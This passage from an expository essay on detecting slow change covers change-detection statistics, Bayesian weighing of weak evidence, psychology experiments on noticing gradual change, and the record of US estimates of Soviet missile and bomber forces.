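| 2 | 105 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 107 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 106 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 109 | 6.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 108 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| 7 | 109 | 6.5 | 29 |

The total passes 20 in year 6. By then no reading has reached 110 and no yearly rise has come near 14.1, so neither of the earlier alarms would have gone off. If the analysts raise h to 25 to reduce false alarms, they have to wait until year 7. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms at that setting, for a chart that tracks falls as well as rises. The simple alarm at 110 would give a false alarm about once in 44 readings.

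This only works if m stays fixed. Suppose analysts apply the rule to the first rival but reset m each year to the previous year's reading. The average addition would then be 1.5 every year, instead of 1.5, then 5.5, then 9.5, and so on. A rival that grew by less than 2.5 a year would usually go undetected, because the allowance would offset each year's rise.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the mathematics behind such rules. An alarm based on a single reading has the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens, but it ignores all earlier readings. CUSUM uses those earlier readings, which helps most when the change is small. In one simulation, the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph, and CUSUM detects the shift after 60 readings. That would take two months with daily readings, but sixty years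 for an agency that writes one estimate a year. A lower threshold in the simulation would have detected the shift faster, but it would also have given a false alarm long before the shift occurred.

For a given rate of false alarms, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the readings differ before and after the change. With bell-shaped errors of constant spread, the divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Mathematicians have proved that a version of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any chosen false-alarm rate, provided the readings are independent and the analyst knows their distribution before and after the change. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) suggests choosing h by deciding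 how long an interval between false alarms is tolerable, setting h to achieve it, and then seeing how much delay results.

The classical proofs assume a single jump to a new level, which poorly describes a rival that keeps growing. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, calculated how long some well-known rules take to respond to a steady trend. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, worked out the shortest possible delay in detecting a change when readings keep moving away from the baseline, as infections do early in a pandemic wave. Continued growth makes detection easier because each new reading carries more evidence than the last. In their example of exponential growth, an analyst can make false alarms far rarer while waiting only slightly longer for a true one.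 But their result assumes that the analyst knows the starting conditions and keeps using them.

### Pooling weak evidence

Much of the evidence about a rival is qualitative, such as a purchase order, a conference paper or a rumor about a new laboratory, and each item may fit both a threatening explanation and a harmless one. Bayes's rule is the correct way to combine such evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, which is her probability, before seeing a new report, that the threat is real, and converts it to odds. She then multiplies the odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the threat is real than if it isn't.

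Suppose an analyst's prior is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and a report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The probability rises to 6 percent, and she can reasonably do nothing. If eleven more such reports arrive and all twelve are independent, she should multiply the odds by 1.2 twelve times, or by about 8.9 in total, which raises the probability to about 32 percent. If she instead judges each report separately against the original 5 percent, as Heuer feared analysts would, she will get 6 percent each time.

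The probability depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. If the twelve reports come from four independent sources, each making the same report three times, the analyst has only four pieces of evidence and the probability is about 10 percent. If they all trace back to one defector, it is still 6 percent. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as a single source with its own credibility. When new information changes that credibility, the analyst has to revise the weight of everything the source reported earlier.

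The analyst also has to account for months without a report. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 could mean that a certain kind of purchase occurs in 60 percent of months if the rival has a secret program and in 50 percent if it doesn't. A month without the purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the odds. Even if the program is real, a typical year would have about seven months with the purchase and five without it, which would bring the probability to only about 6 percent. Reaching 32 percent would take roughly nine years of monthly reports, on average. The first calculation reached 32 percent after only twelve reports because all twelve favored the program. If the analyst had selected those twelve from a larger set and ignored the rest, that result would be far too high.

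It is hard to show that an analyst was too slow to revise a judgment. People often revise their beliefs by less than Bayes's rule requires, but when the evidence is weak, the rule itself requires only a small revision. A critic who says that an agency should have changed its mind sooner needs to show how strong the evidence was on both sides.

### What the models leave out

Analysts may not know the baseline. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) simulated detectors based on wrong assumptions about conditions before and after a change. In some simulations, the running total drifted upward before any change, so only a very high threshold could prevent frequent false alarms. In others, it drifted downward after the change, and detection took very long. In the invented example, if the rival's real starting strength was 104 and analysts believed it was 100, the total would tend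 to rise by 1.5 a year without any growth. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) offers a test that makes few assumptions about the later readings and needs only the mean and variance of the earlier ones, though somebody must have recorded those.

Unlike factory faults and viruses, a rival may deliberately conceal its growth. If the first rival hides half of each year's increase, the chance that the year-5 reading passes 110 falls from 98 to 50 percent. A rival that hides a larger share every year could keep the readings almost flat. Some governments also have reasons to look stronger than they are, and a deceptive parade can set off the same alarm as a real expansion.

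Analysts may also be unsure which variable to measure. They can count submarines accurately and miss that each new one is much quieter than the last. Watching more indicators reduces that danger but produces more false alarms. With twenty independent indicators, each with a 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 37 percent. Even a correct alarm at 110 is only evidence that the rival has grown, which may not be dangerous.

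### Whether to warn or wait

An analyst who has calculated the probability of a threat still has to decide whether it is high enough to justify a warning. If a response would cost C and prevent a loss of L, it is worth making when the probability is greater than C divided by L. For a response that costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10 percent, so the analyst's twelve independent reports would justify a warning but twelve copies of one report would not. If the response would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 20 percent.

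Waiting can also help, because the next report may resolve the uncertainty. Blum and Paté-Cornell built a model that compares the losses from warning now with the expected losses from warning later, and tested it on the ten days before Pearl Harbor. They divided the Pacific into triangles and used documents from 1941 to estimate where American planners thought the Japanese carriers might be going. The planners' beliefs implied about an 86 percent probability that the target was Manila Bay and under 10 percent that it was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is.

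After November 26 the Americans picked up no more radio signals they could attribute to the Japanese carriers. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the ships were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat each silent half-day as a weak signal, because silence is more likely if the carriers are in some places than in others, and their model gradually raises the probability that the fleet is on its way to Oahu. The increase is small, and even on December 6 the model puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent.

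Under the model, the best choice is nevertheless to put Oahu on alert on December 2. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an unwarned attack there would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert, so even a tiny probability of attack justified one. They also assumed that the defenders needed two days to prepare. The carriers needed at least four and a half days to reach Oahu, so an alert on November 27 would have been no better than one slightly later.

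This result depends heavily on the costs, which they chose themselves because they found no record of what American commanders would have given up to avoid each outcome. An analyst also cannot use the model to find out that her prior is wrong. But the model does show that a government can have good reason to act on something it considers very unlikely.

The model has a more serious defect for slow change, because it assumes that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. A rival's growth, however, may stop. Blum and Paté-Cornell themselves consider the model better suited to tactical warning than to long-term strategic warning, partly because it covers only crises someone has already imagined.

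Their idea of a minimum lead time is still useful. Suppose the invented rival becomes dangerous at a strength of 140, which it will reach in year 10, and that a response takes six years. A warning after year 4 is too late. By then, the alarm against the known start has about a 98 percent chance of having gone off at least once, while the year-to-year alarm has a chance of under 30 percent. Waiting from year 3 to year 4 would help the analysts, since the first alarm's chance of having gone off rises from 80 to 98 percent, but after that the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of extra evidence.

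A government can sometimes give itself more time to decide. If a cheap design study in year 4 would shorten the later response from six years to four, the government could put off the expensive decision until year 6. By then it would have two more readings and some idea of whether the growth was continuing.

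## Controlled experiments on noticing gradual change

An ideal analyst would use Bayes's rule and a fixed baseline. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how far people depart from that ideal, usually by paying students to judge balls, dots or photographs. An experimenter knows the right answer and can show one group a gradual change and another group the same change all at once, which is impossible with a rival's navy. The results support part of what Heuer feared. They also show people reacting too strongly to weak evidence, and one well-known experiment on gradual change has failed to replicate.

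### Revising a belief by too little

Suppose one bag holds 70 percent red poker chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1968 that a typical person puts the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70 to 80 percent. The correct answer is 97 percent. Psychologists call this conservatism, or conservative updating, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants.

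Phillips and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments on what increases or reduces conservatism, the tendency to revise probabilities less than the evidence warrants. Participants were usually conservative whatever the starting probabilities, and they remained equally conservative as the data accumulated. Those paid for good answers learned more and differed less from one another. In Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, the task was closer to a warning officer's. Participants watched dots appear in twelve sectors of a simulated radar display and judged, after each dot, which of four possible states was producing them. They were also conservative, even though other displays showed them how likely each dot was under each state.

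Phillips and Edwards found that participants undervalued evidence less as each piece became weaker. This counts against Heuer's view that people are especially likely to give too little weight to evidence that arrives in small pieces. However, the participants had no earlier view of a rival to defend, and nobody asked them to explain away each chip before seeing the next.

Conservatism may also be a sensible habit that looks like a mistake in the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that someone who treats dependent reports as independent, or doubtful reports as reliable, will usually become too confident. Outside the laboratory, reports are often dependent or doubtful. A person who has learned to discount repeated rumors may discount poker chips in the same way, although the chips really are independent. An intelligence analyst who updates by less than the textbook amount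 could therefore be right, particularly if several reports come from one defector.

### Staying close to a starting figure

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting figure when making a new judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

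Another of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations is closer to the problem of slow growth. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and gave a median estimate of 512. The other saw the same numbers in descending order and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The answer is 40,320. They attributed the low estimates to people multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upward by too little, which would also explain why the group that started with the small numbers guessed lower. An analyst who projects compound growth from its early years could make the same error.

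Anchoring has replicated well. The Many Labs project, which repeated classic psychology experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, tested it with four similar questions and found large effects on all of them. But these experiments provide little evidence about when an analyst is staying too close to an old estimate. Any influence from a wheel of fortune is an error, because the number it lands on contains no information about Africa. A good analyst should give considerable weight to last year's estimate of a rival's fleet, because it is evidence about the fleet's size now.

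### Deciding whether conditions have changed

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied when people underreact or overreact to a possible change. They recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago to watch a computer draw colored balls. Each trial began with an urn of mostly red balls. Before every draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each of ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The screen always showed the chance of a switch and the mix in each urn, and more accurate estimates earned more money.

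How much one blue ball should matter depends on the chance of a switch and how different the urns are. If the chance of a switch is 2 percent, and one urn is 60 percent red and the other 60 percent blue, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability that a switch has happened only to 3 percent. If the chance of a switch is 20 percent and each urn is 90 percent one color, the same ball should raise it to 69 percent.

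Participants made some allowance for these differences, but much less than they should have. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it. The hypothesis predicts that people will over-react relatively more when change is rare and the evidence is weak, and under-react more when change is likely and the evidence is strong. In one version of the task, 50 students only had to predict the color of the next ball. The table compares the extreme conditions of the two tasks.

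| | Change rare, evidence weak | Change likely, evidence strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% (2.5% in the prediction task) | 20% |
| Share of the main color in each urn | 60% | 90% |
| Correct revision after a blue ball, in percentage points | 5.6 | 23.1 |
| Participants' actual revision, in percentage points | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| True probability of a switch when participants first predicted blue | 11% | 90% |

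In the prediction task, participants should have predicted blue as soon as the blue urn became the more likely one. They predicted blue far too early when the evidence was weak, but when it was strong they waited until a switch to the blue urn was nearly certain.

Results from the probability task are less clear. Participants revised too little in 11 of its 12 conditions. The shortfall in percentage points was largest where change was likely and the evidence strong, as Massey and Wu expected. But participants made about half of the correct revision there, and only about two-fifths where change was rare and the evidence weak, so the pattern disappears when the shortfall is measured as a proportion. A further experiment with 32 undergraduates gives the prediction better support. Massey and Wu chose the sequences so that the correct final probability was about the same in every condition. Participants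 still tended to answer too high when change was rare and the evidence weak, and too low in the opposite case. Of 27 comparisons between conditions, 23 went in the predicted direction.

How people gave their answers also affected the results. People who could move a probability up or down by small amounts mostly changed it too little, while people who had to choose a color changed their predictions 42 percent more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that the first group may have anchored on their own previous estimates, while the second group could not make small adjustments because they had only two colors to choose from. If so, an agency that edits last year's figure may be slower to recognize change than one that has to answer yes or no when asked whether the rival is now ahead, though the second agency would also raise more false alarms.

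*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* found the same pattern in 30 people whose brain activity the researchers recorded during the task. In published comments, a reviewer objected that many other models could fit the data. For example, participants might have treated every trial as more like the average trial than it was. This would look much like system neglect, so the pattern is better established than its explanation.

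Practice does not seem to remove the problem. Massey and Wu's participants were told after every trial whether and when the switch had happened, yet most of their improvement came in the first quarter of the session. Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found in *Learning to detect change* that how much people learn also depends on the environment.

Massey and Wu also describe an earlier finding by Dale Griffin and Tversky that bears more directly on slow trends. If a coin is biased 70 to 30, either toward heads or toward tails, people find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias toward heads than 32 heads in 60. But the first result makes that bias about 93 percent likely, and the second about 97 percent. The likelihood depends on how many more heads there are than tails, which is three in the short run and four in the long one. A long record with a slight excess is easy to undervalue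 because no part of it is striking, and the cumulative-sum rule is designed to catch this kind of excess.

### Watching a picture change

In all these tasks, participants knew which evidence to look at. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer studied whether people can find a slow change when they don't know where it is (*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, 2000). They made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a chimney present in only one of them. When one picture instantly replaced the other, nine viewers found 97 percent of the objects that had appeared or vanished and 92 percent of the color changes.

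Other viewers saw the first picture dissolve into the second over 12 seconds, and a comparison group saw the two pictures separated by a quarter-second of blank screen. Everyone knew something would change and was looking for it.

| Change | Gradual | After a blank screen | Guessed from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Color changed | 31% | 41% | 20% |

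For objects, the difference between the gradual and blank-screen groups was small enough to be due to chance. A half-faded chimney looks odd, which may have helped the gradual group notice it. A color passing from brown to green looks normal at every stage, and the gradual group did worse on color changes, by about 0.85 standard deviations. That estimate is imprecise because each group had only 12 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Other researchers later changed facial expressions in a scene and found a wider gap, with viewers detecting gradual changes a third as often as interrupted ones.

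Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones within the range tested. Simons and colleagues suspect that viewers of a gradual change expect anything important to catch their eye, so they don't try to memorize the original picture. Viewers who expect an interruption know they will need to remember it. One participant in a pilot study got around this by studying the picture at the start, closing her eyes until the end, and then comparing the final picture with the one she remembered.

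Her method resembles comparing this year's estimate with one from ten years ago, but the experiment is only a loose analogy for intelligence work because it concerns visual attention over a few seconds, and the viewers could not go back to the first picture. Simons and Rensink (2005) warned that people draw unjustified conclusions from change blindness even within the study of vision. For example, a viewer who misses a change may still remember the original picture but not have compared it with the new one.

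### Accepting misconduct that gets worse by degrees

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tried to extend the idea from vision to judgment. In the first of their four experiments, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve somebody else's estimate of how much money it held. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

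For half of the participants, the estimates were honest for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, they rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. The last six rounds were identical for both groups, so any difference in approvals should have come from whether the rise was sudden or gradual. Approvers also had a financial incentive to accept inflated estimates. They earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, or about 56 cents on a $14 estimate, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them $5. Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept the inflated estimates after a gradual rise, partly because they failed to notice it.

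This result should no longer count as evidence, because there is no raw data to check and one of the paper's two authors, Max Bazerman, no longer stands by it. In February 2025, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that the replication did not confirm the original result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims." His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman says that he never had the raw data. A Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. The failed replication does not show that anyone falsified the 2009 data.

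Related research, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, found that people are more likely to behave unethically when temptations grow gradually. This finding cannot replace the lost result, because justifying one's own conduct is different from noticing someone else's.

### When examples become rare

A person's standard for what counts as an example of something can also loosen as examples become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. The effect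 persisted when the experimenters warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

Suppose a navy used to harass its neighbor's ships every week and now does so once a year. Analysts who log hostile incidents may start to include ordinary patrols they once would have ignored. Their annual count could stay level even though the navy's behavior had improved, and each entry would look reasonable to the analyst who made it. Levari and colleagues also found that people narrowed what they counted as blue when blue dots became more common. Similarly, analysts watching a navy grow steadily more aggressive could stop logging its milder provocations.

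This finding conflicts with many studies of visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects, and their experiments suggest that feedback explains much of the difference. People who are told after each answer whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while people who get no feedback tend to widen their definition of it. Analysts of slow change seldom learn whether they were right, so they may behave more like the people who get no feedback, although nobody has run this experiment on analysts.

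Independent studies have not yet fully confirmed the broader claim. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site that organizes replications, nominates the 2018 paper for replication and includes a call for collaborators. The dot results are also the easiest to interpret, because a dot's color can be measured. Whether a face is threatening or a request is unethical is partly a matter of opinion, so a wider definition of either is not necessarily worse.

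### Temperatures and frozen lakes

The way a trend is displayed can change how serious it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), researchers showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures and others whether the town's lake had frozen each year. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, explains that the two sets of data had matched correlations, so the underlying trend was equally strong in both.

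Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature data (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66 percent of the temperature group. The lake group also thought that the temperature itself had changed more. The researchers repeated the result several times, including with real lake records and 247 new participants.

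A further experiment with 398 people indicated why. Yes-or-no data on whether the lake froze made a gradual change look sudden, as though the lake had stopped freezing in a particular year. The researchers' computer model implies that people attribute a slow drift in temperature to ordinary variation but see a similar drift in freezing as a real change in how often the lake freezes.

The experiment does not show that analysts should replace graphs with lists of thresholds crossed. A rating of "impact" has no correct value, so the temperature group may have underrated the change, the lake group may have overrated it, or both. An official could also use such a list to make a rival look more dangerous without changing any facts.

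These participants saw the whole record on one screen, but people living through a slow change usually don't. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore et al., 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to compare how often people in the United States mentioned the weather with local temperatures. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but did so less as those temperatures recurred. The data were consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years.

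This is a shifting baseline like the one Pauly described, but it moves within a few years instead of once a generation. Using climate projections, Moore and colleagues estimated that the difference between actual temperatures and such a baseline would not be clearly distinguishable from zero at any time this century.

This is an observational study, so it cannot rule out other reasons why people stopped mentioning extreme temperatures, such as changes in who used Twitter or what they wanted to discuss. It also measures what people thought worth saying, which may differ from what they noticed. The posts offer some evidence of a difference, because extreme temperatures continued to make their tone more negative after people had stopped mentioning the weather. An analyst who must report what is new could likewise know about a rival's steady growth but leave it out.

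### From students to intelligence analysts

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers who worked alone for an hour or less. Trained analysts may do better, but the little direct evidence gives no reason to assume so. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts comparable sets of probability problems and brief instruction in how to organize the information. Their answers were less coherent before the instruction than after it. Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) compared 36 US intelligence agents with college students on choices between a safe option and a gamble. The agents' decisions changed more than the students' when the same outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains, and the agents were more confident. Neither experiment tested whether analysts notice slow change.

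The experimental tasks differ from intelligence work more than the participants differ from analysts. Massey and Wu told participants the exact chance of a switch and exactly how much evidence each ball provided. Nobody can tell an analyst how often rivals launch secret programs or how much a conference paper proves. Massey and Wu argue that people neglect such background facts because the signal is more noticeable. If so, the neglect could be worse when the facts are unknown. But without those facts, an experimenter couldn't determine the correct judgment, and so couldn't tell over-reaction from under-reaction.

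Massey and Wu's urns also changed abruptly, between one ball and the next, although the evidence of the change accumulated slowly. A rival that grows by 4 percent a year has no single moment of change. The dissolving photographs did change gradually, but over 12 seconds, and they tested attention more than judgment. Moore and colleagues followed change over years but did not control what people saw. The studies therefore cover separate parts of the analyst's problem.

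Working in an agency could make gradual change easier or harder to notice. Analysts can look up old estimates, which the viewers of the photographs could not, and a colleague may notice what they have missed. But Kam argued that colleagues who share a conception may only make one another more confident. Analysts also face a rival who may be trying to deceive them, which participants in the computerized ball-drawing experiment did not.

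Errors of judgment do not always lead to bad decisions. *What if you are not Bayesian?* reports two experiments in which people revised their own forecasts of a recession after receiving new information. When the reliability of that information did not depend on whether a recession was coming, they tended to over-react if they had thought a recession unlikely and under-react if they had thought it likely. When it did depend on that, they generally revised too little. An error changes the decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold for action. These errors rarely did so, and their consequences were usually minor.

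A direct test of Heuer's claim would give two groups of analysts the same twenty reports on an unfamiliar country. One group would receive them one at a time over several weeks and write a short assessment after each, while the other would read them all together. If the first group's final assessments were less accurate, the gradual arrival of the evidence would be the likely cause. Half of the cases would have to describe a rival that was not growing, since otherwise analysts who always saw a threat would score well. Researchers would need about 100 analysts in each group, more than twice as many as Mandel had in total, to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in the lake experiment.

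## The statistical record of serial intelligence estimates

Nobody has run that experiment, but serial intelligence estimates in government files are a rough substitute. These are successive official assessments of the same question, each written with the previous one at hand. American agencies produced them on Soviet forces for decades, and enough are now public for historians to compare them with one another and with what the Soviet Union built. The comparison has no control group, but it shows both large overestimates and large underestimates.

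### Testing a series of forecasts against itself

A good forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, so only news should change it. News is unpredictable, so the last revision should not help predict the next one. If upward revisions keep following upward revisions, the forecaster probably used only part of the evidence at first and is adding the rest later.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed this as a test of forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. To apply the test, a researcher collects successive forecasts for the same date, calculates each revision, and estimates how it depends on the one before:

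revision in year t = a + b × (revision in year t − 1) + error

If the forecaster uses the evidence fully, a and b should both be zero. A positive b means the forecaster revises too slowly, and a negative b means he overreacts and then has to reverse part of each change.

Suppose two analysts forecast how many missiles a rival will have in 2035. In the second year, both receive strong evidence that the number will be about 260. One analyst closes only half of the remaining gap between their forecast and 260 each year. The other moves their forecast to 260 at once, then makes small changes as news arrives.

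| Year of forecast | Slow analyst | Revision | Prompt analyst | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 180 | +80 | 260 | +160 |
| 3 | 220 | +40 | 258 | −2 |
| 4 | 240 | +20 | 246 | −12 |
| 5 | 250 | +10 | 260 | +14 |
| 6 | 255 | +5 | 255 | −5 |

For the slow analyst, b is 0.5, so each revision tends to be half the size of the one before. Anyone who knew this could have seen the rise of 80 in year 2, expected further rises of 40, 20, 10 and so on, and reached an estimate of 260, years before the analyst did. For the prompt analyst, b is about −0.02.

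The test doesn't require knowing how many missiles the rival really had, which governments may never find out. But it can't detect the error of an analyst who repeats the same wrong number every year, because that analyst makes no revisions. One series also proves little, because even if each revision were equally likely to go up or down, four more rises would follow an initial rise one time in 16.

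Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Slow revision is therefore common among forecasters who do not work from secret reports about an adversary.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The best-known American errors about Soviet forces were overestimates. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the declassified estimates with later figures. Between 1955 and 1957, the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as refueling tankers. By 1958, CIA analysts had lowered the estimate, using photographs from U-2 spy planes and a detailed study of Soviet aircraft factories.

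A "missile gap" replaced it after the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The table gives the upper ends of some later forecasts.

| Forecast | ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| National estimate, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| National estimate, August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 200 |
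| National estimate, June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 200 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

Garthoff attributes the errors to a shortage of information and a preference for worst cases, which analysts considered prudent. Army and Navy intelligence gave lower figures that were closer to the truth. The agencies also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took it as a sign of technical trouble. The Air Force thought that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961.

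The missile gap began with overreaction rather than slow revision. Before Sputnik, estimates put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Analysts then moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and later had to move it back, a reversal that counts as overreaction in Nordhaus's test. But the Air Force was slow to lower its forecast for mid-1965, when the Soviets actually had 209 ICBMs. It predicted up to 1,200 in December 1960 and had cut that only to 1,150 six months later.

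In the same years, the agencies underestimated how many medium- and intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union could aim at Western Europe. For successive estimates, Garthoff gives the number of launchers at which the agencies expected deployment to level off.

| Date of estimate | Expected final number | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 250 | |
| December 1960 | 250 | 0 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | +37.5 |
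| September 1961 | 350–450 | +112.5 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | +200 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | +125 |

The force reached 709. No revision lowered the estimate, and Nordhaus's equation gives a b of about 0.43. But the series provides only four pairs of revisions, and the standard error is as large as b. The estimates also came at uneven intervals and put the leveling-off in different years, so the test applies to them only loosely. Soviet leaders may have enlarged the program after 1960, in which case some of the increases were responses to real news.

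Garthoff thinks the analysts had enough information but misjudged what Moscow wanted. They saw the long-range contest with the United States as central and Europe as peripheral, and assumed that Soviet planners did too. This is mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will reason, choose and build as you would.

The revision test can miss large errors, as estimates of Soviet military manpower show. The armed forces grew from less than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to around 4 million by the late 1950s. US estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million during the early and middle 1950s. The test therefore had few revisions to examine, even though the analysts had missed most of a large rise and the fall that followed.

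### Albert Wohlstetter's count of 51 forecasts

After the missile gap, many American writers on arms control came to believe that Washington habitually exaggerated Soviet plans. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist and Roberta Wohlstetter's husband, tried to test this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Defense Secretary's annual posture statements from 1962 to 1972, leaving out short-term forecasts that depended mainly on launchers already under construction. He compared the 51 forecasts with later official figures for what the Soviet Union had deployed.

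| | ICBMs | Submarine-launched missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Midpoint of range too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High end of range too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Average midpoint as a share of the actual number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

The errors look larger if the comparison excludes missiles the United States already knew about. The actual increase averaged three times the midpoint of the forecast increase for ICBMs and about double for submarine-launched missiles. Wohlstetter found no systematic improvement in the forecasts as information accumulated, even though American intelligence collection got much better over the decade.

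His explanation resembles a shifting baseline. Officials and their critics argued each year about the latest change in Soviet forces and what it meant for the next US budget. Whenever construction of one type of missile paused, perhaps because of the weather or because a new model was coming, someone announced that the buildup was "leveling off". In January 1968 the Pentagon reported that the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, and that it expected growth to slow. Its classified forecast for 1972 was far too low.

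The count is an indirect test of the intelligence agencies. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes the data as coming from intelligence reports, but Wohlstetter says he chose the posture statements. They contained precise numbers, and the Secretary used them to justify weapons programs. The Secretary had said his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. If that was true throughout, the agencies' figures were at least as low as his, but Wohlstetter did not score them separately.

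The forecasts were far from independent. Many concerned the same missiles a year apart, so a single Soviet decision to keep building could make a whole series too low. If the forecasts had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of so few high midpoints would have been less than one in a trillion. But the 51 forecasts cover four kinds of weapon in one decade and are better understood as a few large errors than as 49 separate ones.

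*Foreign Policy* printed several replies with Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, accused him of attacking a straw man, since serious analysts did not believe that Washington always overestimated. They argued that Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a technical breakthrough, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the result, and finally surprised by how long production continued. In their view, Wohlstetter had documented only the last of these errors.

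Halperin and Stone also objected that he counted launchers and ignored what the missiles could do. In 1970 the Defense Secretary had said that the Soviet Union could have missiles with several independently aimed warheads by mid-1971, but it was still testing them in 1974. Paul Nitze, another former Pentagon official, recalled that early-1960s forecasts of Soviet missile defenses had included about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

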